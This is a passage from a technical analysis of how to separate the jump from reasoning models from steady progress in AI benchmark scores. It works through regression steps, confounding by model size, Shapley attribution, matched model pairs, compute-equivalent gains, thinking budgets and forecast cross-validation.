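Here t̄ is a class's average release date. The weights w add up to 1, and each is the class's share of the total squared deviation of release dates from their class averages. For the 23 records in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, t* is 24 January 2025. The regression gives a shared slope of 10.5 points a year and a step of 7.6 points. Fitting a separate line to each class gives a gap of 4.7 points on 12 September 2024. The extra 2.9 points come from the difference in slope between the classes, which widens the gap between September and January.

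The regression can also underestimate the jump. In the invented pace history, the new class improves twice as fast as the old one but brings no jump. Fitting a shared slope to years 0 to 4, with the new class starting in year 2, gives a step of −6 points. Analysts should therefore check whether separate slopes fit better before they interpret Δ as a jump.

### How overlap between date and class widens the errors

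Because reasoning models are newer on average, the effects of date and class are hard to tell apart, and the estimated step becomes less precise. Its variance is

Var(Δ) = σ² / (S · (1 − r²))

where σ² is the variance of the errors, r is the correlation between date and class, and S = n₀·n₁/n depends on the number of models in each class (n₀ and n₁) and in total (n). The factor 1/(1 − r²) is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. It is 1 if date and class are unrelated and grows without limit as r approaches 1. The standard error grows with its square root.

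| Data | r² | VIF | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson & Holmes, 22 models | 0.21 | 1.26 | 12% |
| ECI records, 23 models | 0.54 | 2.19 | 48% |
| Two equal classes, evenly spaced dates, no overlap | 0.75 | 4 | 100% |

For the ECI records, the correlation reduces precision as much as losing more than half of the models would. The same factor applies to b because the equation has only two predictors. With more predictors, r² becomes the share of one predictor's variation that the others together explain. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) used VIFs in this way to check a regression whose indicators for a change of script and a change of language were correlated.

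The estimate can be untrustworthy even when the VIF is low. Analysts often treat values above 5 or 10 as a warning, but the last row of the table has a VIF of only 4. In that row, every reasoning model is newer than every ordinary model, so Δ depends entirely on the assumption that the old trend continued in a straight line. The VIF measures how much the correlation between release date and class reduces the precision of the estimate, not whether that assumption is right. Comparing only models from the same period, as Meng and colleagues did for hard programming problems, relies less on the assumption.

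### The Watson & Holmes benchmark

Leelawat and Griffin report that over nine months AI models rose from the lower quartile of human players to about the top 5% on their detective benchmark. They attribute about half of this rise to a jump and the rest to steady progress, based on a plot of the best models' scores with trend lines. They report no regression, but their tables give the release date, class and score of all 22 models, which is enough to run one.

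The regression on their labels and dates gives a step of 0.67 points (standard error 0.21, 95% interval 0.23 to 1.10) and a slope of 0.16 points per year (standard error 0.22, 95% interval −0.31 to 0.62). The slope's interval is wide enough that the data are compatible with both no steady progress and fast progress. Separate slopes for the two classes are almost the same, at 0.17 for completion models and 0.13 for reasoning models, so a shared slope is reasonable.

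GPT-4o scored 1.10 in May 2024 and o3-pro scored 2.14 in June 2025. The regression predicts a rise of 0.84 points over those 13 months, 80% of it from the step between model classes.

The best models in each class give a different answer. Among completion models these are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (1.45), and a line through them rises by 0.35 points a year. Among reasoning models they are o1 (1.66), o3 (2.04) and o3-pro, which improved by about 0.65 a year. On 12 September 2024, the date the paper gives for o1, the completion line is at 1.22, about the 25th percentile of the human players. The release of o3-pro, which scored at the 99th percentile, came nine months later. This may be the rise that Leelawat and Griffin describe, although they place it in 2025. It divides as follows:

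- old-trend continuation: 0.26 points (28%)
- level shift: 0.44 points (48%)
- slope change: 0.22 points (24%)

The jump is therefore about half of the rise, as Leelawat and Griffin say. The other half was gradual, but its rate was not constant, because nearly half of it comes from reasoning models improving faster than completion models had. The jump's share depends on the starting point and on the date at which the analyst measures the gap between the classes.

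| Rise | Total | Gap when o1 appears | Gap in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion line in September 2024 to o3-pro | 0.92 | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-4o to o3-pro | 1.04 | 43% | 64% |
| GPT-4o to o3-pro, corrected label and dates | 1.04 | 38% | 68% |

Using percentiles would change the split again, with the jump from the completion line to o1 making up 52 of the 74 percentile points gained, or 70%, because percentiles leave little room for improvement near the top. The percentiles are also very uncertain because they come from only five players. GPT-4.1 is nominally at the 53rd percentile, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to 91.

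Leelawat and Griffin estimate the uncertainty of a single run's score at 0.17 points, combining 0.15 from having only 37 questions and 0.08 from variation between runs. Every model answered the same questions, so part of the question error cancels when comparing models. The variation between runs does not cancel, and it alone gives the 0.44-point jump a standard error of about 0.10, so "about half" could easily mean a third or two-thirds.

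Part of the jump may also come from the prompt. The standard instructions told models to answer "concisely, without explanations", which discourages a completion model from working step by step, while a reasoning model can still do so before it answers. When the researchers asked for a discussion first, GPT-4.1 rose from 1.45 to 1.60 and GPT-5 fell from 2.10 to 2.02, narrowing the gap from 0.65 to 0.42. With a third prompt, which also asked models to criticise and revise their answers, the gap was 0.68. Leelawat and Griffin consider differences below 0.17 unlikely to be meaningful, so these results are only a reason to repeat the comparison with more runs.

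### Correcting the labels and dates

The paper lists DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model, but that model answers without a separate thinking stage. Several release dates also differ from those in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Date in the paper | Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 October 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| o3-mini | 16 April 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
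| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2025 |

The paper uses the release date of o1-preview for o1. For version 0.3 of Mistral 7B, it uses 27 September 2023, which is the date Epoch AI gives for version 0.1. Epoch AI has no entry for version 0.3, so the refits below keep the paper's date. All other differences between the paper's dates and Epoch AI's are less than two weeks.

| Fit | Step (standard error) | Points a year (standard error) |
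|---|---|---|
| All 22 models, as in the paper | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.16 (0.22) |
| DeepSeek-V3 relabelled | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.23) |
| Relabelled, with Epoch AI's dates | 0.62 (0.22) | 0.21 (0.25) |
| Both corrections, with a term for small models | 0.45 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.14) |
| Both corrections, 12 larger models only | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.32 (0.27) |
| Both corrections, without OpenAI's models | 0.60 (0.18) | 0.27 (0.18) |

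The corrections lower the step by only 0.05 points. Dropping Mistral 7B as well gives a step of 0.65 and a slope of 0.10. OpenAI made 12 of the 22 models, including all the best ones in both classes, but the step is about as large without OpenAI's models. That comparison is weak because only ten models remain, and three of the five completion models among them are small.

### Model size as a confounder

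The scores scatter around the regression line by about 0.42 points, more than twice the measurement error of 0.17. Most of the scatter comes from model size. Ten of the 22 models are small: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B and the six mini and nano models from OpenAI. Adding an indicator for small models raises the share of variation the regression explains from 47% to 83%. A small model scores 0.67 points lower than a larger one with the same release date and class, a difference as large as the step between classes in the original fit.

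Size changes the estimated step because small models are not evenly divided between the classes. After the label correction, they make up six of the ten completion models but only four of the twelve reasoning models. Leaving size out therefore makes completion models look worse than they are:

step without size = step with size + γ·d

Here γ is the effect of being small (−0.67), and d is how much more common small models are in the reasoning class after adjusting for date (−0.25, meaning they are less common). Their product is 0.17, which is the difference between the steps of 0.62 and 0.45.

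Small models also lower the slope. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano eleven months after GPT-4o, but it scored 0.50 to GPT-4o's 1.10. The lower score reflects companies' move into selling smaller models rather than a reversal of progress. Among the twelve larger models, the slope is 0.32, close to the 0.35 from the best completion models, and the step is 59% of the predicted rise from May 2024 to June 2025, within the range from the best models. Most of the disagreement between the full regression and Leelawat and Griffin's claim therefore comes from the small models. Only four of the twelve larger models are completion models, so the standard errors are still too large to determine the step's exact share.

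A yes-or-no indicator is a crude measure of size. Parameter counts would be better, but companies seldom publish them for closed models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 100 open models on 1,400 questions about facts, many of them obscure, that a model has to remember because it can't work them out. After accounting for size, Li found that accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The rate would have been about ten times as high if models had improved as quickly at storing facts efficiently as they have at other tasks. On such a test, a trend line that ignores size would mostly measure growth in model size. Li's result doesn't carry over to detective cases or mathematics, where better training can help a model of the same size.

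The effect of size may change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) allows for this by modeling the logit of the score using the logarithm of the parameter count, a smooth time trend, and an indicator for the late period that can change the effect of size. It also fits the 98th percentile of scores instead of the average, which estimates what the best model of each size can do while keeping small models in the data, not just a handful of record scores. Another solution is to compare versions of the same base model with and without reasoning, which holds size fixed.

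### Dividing the credit between correlated causes

Researchers often report how much of the variation in scores each cause explains, usually using R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for. If the causes are correlated, the share attributed to each can depend on the order in which they enter the regression. On the original Watson & Holmes data, release date and class together have an R² of 46%.

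| Order of entry | Credit to date | Credit to class |
|---|---|---|
| Date first | 17% | 29% |
| Class first | 1% | 45% |
| Average | 9% | 37% |

The variable entered first is assigned all the variation that release date and class both explain. From the same equation with the same coefficients, someone who enters date first could report that steady progress explains more than a third of the fit, while someone who enters class first could report that it explains almost nothing.

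The last row is the Shapley average, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a joint payoff among players. For two causes, the credit to date is

½ · [R²(date) + R²(date and class) − R²(class)]

With more causes, the analyst adds them to the regression in every possible order, which means six orders for three causes. Each cause's share is the average amount it adds to R² across those orders. The shares always add up to the total R² and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

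Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading companies have proprietary techniques that give them an advantage beyond larger training runs. Their regression is

logit(score) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + e

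The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and is corrected for guessing. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and period and developer are each represented by a set of indicator variables. The regression explains 53% of the variation. The Shapley average attributes 32 percentage points of this to compute and the other 21 to period and developer combined. Across four versions of the sample, the share for progress common to all developers ranged from 3% to 10%, and the share for developer ranged from 14% to 34%.

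The same regression gives a very different picture of progress at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. In logits this is a gain of 2.5, which Mertens and colleagues divide by multiplying each coefficient by the change in its variable:

| Source of the gain | Logits |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
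| Progress common to all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |

Compute accounts for more than the entire gain but explains only a third of the variation among models. Both results can hold because the Shapley shares describe why the 809 models in the sample differ from one another, and most of those models are far from the frontier. The frontier split instead describes how one model came to be better than another, and the order of the causes doesn't affect it because each contribution is calculated directly from the fitted equation. A claim that half of a rise came from a step, such as Leelawat and Griffin's, is also about how one model came to be better than another, so it can't be tested with Shapley shares of R².

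The frontier figures depend on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Without such estimates, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek-V3. The contribution of compute then falls from 2.9 to 1.5 logits but is still the largest contribution.

Shapley shares also depend on how common each kind of model is. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of the main analysis because they had no data on how much computation those models use while answering. Adding them back didn't change the Shapley shares, but it made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on training compute. Ten models among more than 800 can't explain much of the total variation, even if reasoning adds a lot to each one. In Watson & Holmes, where 13 of the 22 models are labeled as reasoning models, a step of the same size would explain far more of the variation.

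Averaging over orders also does not establish a cause. If a class label had no effect of its own but was correlated with later dates, it would still receive half of what it explains alone. Given enough data, its regression coefficient would be close to zero, so the coefficient is the better guide to whether the class matters.

The period terms in the "Secret Sauce" regression also show how leaving out compute can distort a trend. With compute held fixed, models from the middle period (starting October 2023) scored 0.70 logits higher than models from the first period, and models from the last period (starting July 2024) scored 0.69 higher than the first. Nearly all of the shared improvement had arrived by the middle period, and later gains among these ordinary models came from compute and other sources. A regression on date alone would combine the shared improvement with those later gains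 and show a steadier rise.

### How much release date explains alone

Two studies from 2026 measured how well release date alone predicts benchmark scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 major models released from 2019 to 2025 and fitted a straight line for each benchmark. Date explained from 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Zhu's study, date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind twelve benchmarks, whether the trend was a straight line (48%) or an S-shaped curve (51%).

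Release date explains only 17% of the variance in Watson & Holmes scores, mainly because the sample contains many small models and most of its releases fall within 15 months. R² is a poor measure of how fast models improve, because it also depends on the length of the period. Even if the yearly pace is the same, a longer period raises R² because the release dates vary more while the scatter between models stays the same.

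A regression on date alone is a poor measure of steady progress because it attributes to date everything that arrived over time. On the 58 models for which Zhu had compute data, adjusting for date reduced the main factor's share of the common variation by 16.5 percentage points. Adjusting for both date and training compute reduced it by only 9.3 points. Zhu thinks this is probably because later models are also larger, so the two variables split the variation they share. Class labels overlap with date in the same way. On Watson & Holmes, scores rise by 0.49 points a year in a regression on date alone, and adding the class indicator reduces that to 0.16.

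## Comparing matched pairs of models

A regression has to estimate the effects of release date and size to isolate the effect of class. Comparing a matched pair of models avoids most of this work. Both models are built on the same or nearly the same base, the model produced by the first and largest stage of training, but only one reasons before it answers. The base's size, data and design affect both scores, so those effects largely cancel when an analyst subtracts one score from the other.

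### What a pair measures

If both models came out on the same date t, subtracting their equations leaves

difference = Δ + g·(t − τ)

The old trend cancels, so the estimate no longer depends on GPT-4 or on extending the old line. The slope change g remains, so a pair from July 2025 gives the gap between the classes in that month. That gap equals the jump Δ only if both classes improve at the same rate.

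Matched models still differ in other ways. The reasoning model had extra training on top of the base model, and it writes far more before it answers. If it came out months later, the company also had time to improve its data and methods. These differences can widen the gap between the two models, but the gap can also be too small if the ordinary model learned from a reasoning model's output.

When both models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of formal logic with 1,379 questions, uses this formula:

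difference in percentage points = 100·(n₀₁ − n₁₀)/n

Here n₀₁ is the number of questions that only the thinking version gets right, n₁₀ is the number only the non-thinking version gets right, and n is the total. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose n₀₁ = 150, n₁₀ = 30, and n = 1,379. The difference is 8.7 points, with a standard error of 0.9. If each version had answered a different set of 1,379 questions and scored around 50%, the standard error would be about 1.9.

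Even when the result changes on the same question, the cause may not be a difference in reasoning. The benchmark's researchers examined 52 pairs of answers, selected because the result had changed. They confirmed 17 improvements and 5 regressions, attributed 14 changes to faults in the grading or the question, and could not reach a conclusion on the other 16.

### Six pairs on the ECI

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores include six useful pairs. The 90% intervals for the individual scores are 3.4 to 8 points wide. The table combines each pair's two intervals assuming symmetric and independent errors, so the intervals for the gaps are rough.

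| Ordinary model (ECI) | Reasoning model (ECI) | Days between releases | Gap | Rough 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 25 | 6.6 | 2.7 to 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.8) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (136.2) | 15, ordinary model later | 0.4 | −4.3 to 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 (137.1) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (142.0) | 65 | 4.9 | 2.0 to 7.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (127.7) | Magistral Small (134.2) | 85 | 6.5 | 2.4 to 10.6 |
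| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (144.8) | 0 | 5.7 | 2.0 to 9.5 |
| Kimi K2 (140.6) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 117 | 5.5 | 2.4 to 8.7 |

The average gap is 4.9 points, close to the 4.7-point jump between the class trends. Five of the six gaps lie between 4.9 and 6.6. The Gemini pair's gap is outside that range, but its interval is wide enough to include 4.7, and errors this large could produce all the scatter in the table.

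The close agreement is partly luck, because the pairs come from a later period than the jump. The class lines were 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and have been moving apart since. By 25 July 2025, when Alibaba released both Qwen models, the lines were 11.4 points apart with GPT-4 in the old series and 7.9 without it. The Qwen gap was 5.7, and its interval excludes 11.4 but not 7.9. DeepSeek's first pair, from the previous winter, is consistent with either version. The pairs don't show that the advantage of reasoning on a shared base grew during 2025, and they fit the smaller slope change better than the larger one. But there are few pairs, and none comes from OpenAI or Anthropic.

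### Choosing the ordinary model

The gap depends heavily on which ordinary model the analyst picks. DeepSeek-R1 is 6.6 points ahead of the V3 released a month earlier, but only 2.6 ahead of the V3 released two months later. Alibaba's first Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025, can switch thinking on and off and scored 139.6. The Instruct version, released three months later with no thinking stage, scored almost the same.

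Outsiders have to guess which base models OpenAI used for its reasoning models. In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI took GPT-4o as the likely base of o1. On the ECI, o1-preview is 6.7 points ahead of the previous month's version of GPT-4o. The full o1 is 13.3 points ahead of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3 is 17.7 points ahead of that same version. Ho and Berg thought it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 instead, which would cut its lead over its base to 9.5 points.

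The OpenAI gaps grow because the reasoning models improve while the ordinary model they are compared with stays the same. In the other pairs, companies kept improving the ordinary model too. A new ordinary model better approximates what the old class would have become, unless its improvement came from reasoning training. For example, according to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek partly distilled even the first DeepSeek-V3 from an early version of R1, which it had built on an older base model. The 6.6-point gap therefore probably understates the effect.

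*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a reasoning model (Think) and an ordinary model (Instruct) built on the same base, both from the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 family. At 32 billion parameters, the latest Think model beat the latest Instruct model on all 16 ability benchmarks used to test both, by an average of 11 points. The gap ranged from 3 points on MATH, where both scored above 93%, to 29 on LiveCodeBench.

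These gaps were much larger earlier in training. Both models went through fine-tuning on example answers, then tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, Think led by 58 points after the first stage and by 20 after the last. Most of the narrowing came from reinforcement learning, which raised the Instruct model's score from 23% to 58%.

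Ettinger and colleagues also began fine-tuning the Instruct model from the first-stage Think model, not from the base model. In a test on a smaller version, this starting point added 3.3 points on average across ten benchmarks. A model that answers without a thinking stage can therefore have had a good deal of reasoning training, and its score is not what the old class would have reached alone.

### Converting the gain into training compute

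Ho and Berg expressed the benefit of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the older method would have needed to reach the same score. They first collected the training compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form the curve is

score = σ(α·(log₁₀C − m))

C is the training compute, m is the value of log₁₀C at which the score is 50%, and α is the gain in logits from ten times more compute. Next they took the reasoning model's score, s, and read the curve backwards to find the compute C* at which an ordinary model would reach it:

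log₁₀C* = m + logit(s)/α

Dividing C* by the training compute of the ordinary model in the pair gives the compute-equivalent gain.

The estimated compute gain is sensitive to the models' scores and to how steeply scores rise with compute. Suppose the ordinary model scores 50%, the reasoning model scores 75%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds one logit. The reasoning model's improvement is then equivalent to using about 12 times as much compute. If the curve is twice as steep, the estimate falls to 3.5 times. With the original curve, a reasoning model score of 80% raises the estimate to 24 times, and a score of 95% raises it to almost 900 times. Near the ceiling, a few extra correct answers can therefore raise the estimate enormously.

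Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond from GPT-4o to o1 at high effort. They repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, which has high-school contest problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of AIME, and with other reasoning models that might share GPT-4o's base. The estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. Very little of this gain came from larger training runs, since the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

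Anthropic's Claude was the only other family with enough data. Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg treated the October 2024 version of 3.5 as its base. The results were similar to those for GPT-4o but varied between benchmarks. With up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On the ECI, Claude 3.7 scores 7.5 points higher than 3.5, but it was released four months later.

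Ho and Berg called several parts of their own method suspicious. They had few models, some test questions may have been in the training data, and the assumed pairs may be wrong. Newer models in a family are also usually trained with better methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve attributes the gains from both to compute, which makes it too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too small.

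*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI survey of progress in training methods, still has the 10-fold figure as its only estimate specific to reasoning models, because companies publish too little about compute used after the base stage to fit a trend. The survey's best guess for all improvements in methods and data is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. On those figures, early reasoning models added roughly as much as one ordinary year of better methods, at least on mathematics and science tests.

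According to the survey, a new method may help large models more than small ones, so a single number may not describe the gain. In one experiment it cites, the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. Reasoning training may behave similarly, since it would plausibly have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. If so, a 10-fold gain on GPT-4o would be a poor guide to the gain on a much larger base model.

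### Better training or more thinking

A reasoning model can score higher because training made it better at solving problems or because it spends longer on each one. These effects can be partly separated in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. Ho and Berg attributed the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with extended thinking off to training, and the further gain from turning it on to thinking time. The two gains were roughly equal. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, if a 10-fold gain is split evenly, each part is about 3.2-fold.

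But Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off, so part of the "training" gain also came from longer output. Toby Ord (2025) corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by drawing a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different output lengths and measuring how far Claude 3.5 fell below it. That distance is the gain from training at equal output length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

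| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord notes that the straight line exaggerates the last figure, because scores can't keep falling in a straight line as they approach zero. With an S-shaped curve, longer thinking still accounts for most of the gain.

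The equal-length comparison is fairer, but it doesn't settle how much of the gain comes from training. Without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 might have gained little from thirty times as many tokens, and Ord accepts that training teaches a model to use long working productively. Fully separating the effects of training and thinking time would require a fourth measurement, the older model's score when it writes just as much. If extra length did nothing for that model, removing the training would eliminate the whole gain, and removing the thinking time would eliminate most of it. The two causes work together, so their shares depend on which one the analyst adds first.

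Switching off a model's thinking doesn't make it equivalent to an ordinary model either. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. As accuracy rose, the models' answers became longer and more reflective, and their internal activity became more like their activity in thinking mode. They conclude that much of the gain came from reviving abilities the models already had in thinking mode.

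*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 26.7% with thinking off, but lowered it from 45.8% to 22.2% with thinking on. Comparing the model before and after training in only one mode would have missed the opposite result in the other.

The settings also differ between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families using each company's lightest thinking setting. Anthropic sets a cap on tokens, OpenAI and Google offer levels of effort, and Together AI has an on/off switch. For one family, the comparison was between minimal and low thinking rather than off and on. Gaps between "on" and "off" are therefore not directly comparable across companies.

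Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to treating every increase in output as extra effort. A model that can handle bigger tasks will write more, just as a person needs more hours for a bigger job. On this view, thinking time explains a gain only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. The objection matters for time horizons, where the tasks get longer, but has less force against Ord's split, because both Claude models answered the same questions. The essay's graphs use made-up data, and its conclusion that most progress in 2025 did not come from a rise in this relative cost is a judgement rather than a measured result.

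The split also affects how long the faster pace can last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If the estimate is right, it would soon become impractical to keep up the pace through training alone, and more of the gain would have to come from longer, more expensive answers.

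### Where reasoning did not help

Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary partners on each benchmark Epoch tracks. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. They barely beat the trend for ordinary models on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI had likewise found little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

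One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Images may be another obstacle. Neither explanation fits every case. Reasoning models did better on VPCT, which also uses images. O1 and several later reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative answers. The 10% figure may also be too low for ordinary use, since benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers, and reasoning models are strongest on those.

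Thinking can even lower the scores of newer models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 without thinking and 0.82 with it. On four tasks that Gemma 4 31B had almost mastered, thinking made no difference.

The most controlled evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) had one large model answer the same prompts with thinking on and off, then trained small models on one set of answers or the other. The models in each pair therefore differed only in whether their training answers included written-out reasoning. Across five model sizes, two prompt collections and four kinds of test, the reasoning version did better in 28 of 40 comparisons.

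Most of the losses occurred in general tests after training on mathematics prompts. After training on general prompts, the largest models gained 21 points on open-ended mathematics and 8 on general multiple-choice questions, where the smallest lost 6. These models learned by imitating a reasoning model, not through reinforcement learning, and had at most 14 billion parameters, so leading models may not gain by the same amounts. Still, the results show that the effect of reasoning varies with the model's size and the kind of test, even when nothing else differs. The Olmo gaps vary just as widely between tests. Any single figure for the jump, including the 4.7 points on the ECI, is an average over a particular mix of benchmarks.

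### The thinking budget

A reasoning model's lead also depends on how much it is allowed to write. In Ord's figures for MATH level 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 6 points ahead of Claude 3.5 at equal length and 34 points ahead with the longest thinking. Both measurements are correct, and which one is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to know what training added at a fixed answer length or the best score available.

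The reasoning models' advantage can disappear if the analyst also counts training compute. Boizard and colleagues' reasoning versions used 5 to 20 times as many tokens, and that compute could instead train a larger ordinary model. On open-ended mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter ordinary model scored about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and took 1.6 times less compute to train. At equal compute, the ordinary models were as good or better in most cases. Reasoning models were competitive mainly on open-ended tasks and at 7 billion parameters or more.

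*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how leading models' scores rise with the inference budget. The researchers tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 in the same scaffold. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the researchers counted the best submission. In some runs, the models also received feedback on whether an answer was correct.

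| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
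| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, with margins of 10 to 11 points. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback, and without feedback the gain was 8.3 points. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous, but HealthBench barely improved even though its budget rose more than 600-fold.

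McFadyen and colleagues then divided the progress between generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five runs. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs for those tasks, and reliability is how often it solves them. They added a set of hacking exercises as a sixth benchmark. Reach improved with each generation on all six benchmarks, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

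The token budget matters more for newer models because they improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, often with long runs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. A low limit would therefore cut off more of the newer models' ability and make progress look slower. A small budget would have shown their advantage well if they had mainly become more efficient, reaching the same scores with fewer tokens.

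The study covers only reasoning models, so its results bear on the slope change within the new class, not the original jump. The same logic also applies to the jump, probably more strongly. A non-reasoning model usually stops after a short answer and leaves most of a large budget unused, and extra attempts may not make up for this. On the hard programming problems that Meng and colleagues studied, models released before o1 solved far fewer problems within ten attempts than newer models solved in one.

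McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at the same budgets, over a wide range. For a matched pair, this means reporting the gap at several budgets, starting with one that the ordinary model uses. Their own curves are limited to one scaffold and twelve FrontierMath problems.

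## Comparing growth curves and testing them on later models

Curves with a jump, a bend or smooth acceleration can all fit past scores closely and still give different forecasts. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, eighteen models, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), beat every earlier release. The table compares four curves fitted to those eighteen scores by least squares.

| Curve | Share of variation explained | Forecast for 12 November 2026 |
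|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 93.8% | 166.9 |
| Quadratic (smooth acceleration) | 96.7% | 173.7 |
| Hinge | 98.8% | 169.6 |
| Separate lines for the two classes | 99.3% | 168.0 |

Every curve explains more than 90% of the variation, because any rising curve follows rising scores fairly well. But the forecasts are almost 7 points apart, which is about six months of progress at the reasoning models' pace. The separate lines fit best, but they have twice as many parameters as the straight line, and their split date was chosen knowing when reasoning models arrived. A closer fit to old scores doesn't show which curve the next model will follow.

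### Expanding-window cross-validation

The usual remedy is to hide some of the data and see how well each curve predicts it. Ordinary cross-validation hides a random part, which is suitable for checking a measurement but not a forecast, because the curve can use later models to predict earlier ones. Expanding-window cross-validation hides only the future:

1. Choose a cut-off date and hide every later score.
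2. Fit each curve to the earlier scores.
3. Extend the curves and compare them with the hidden scores over a fixed period, such as the next six months.
4. Move the cut-off forward by one observation and repeat.
5. Average the errors over all the cut-offs.

The usual error measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(Σ(actual − forecast)²/n)

It is in the same units as the scores, but the squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

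For example, a cut-off at GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 leaves eleven of the eighteen records for fitting. Four more records followed within six months. The separate lines missed those four by 1.4 points on this measure, the single line by 1.8, the hinge by 3.4 and the quadratic by 7.7. Scores had risen quickly from o1-mini to o3, and the quadratic extended that acceleration into later months, so it predicted 166 for GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.

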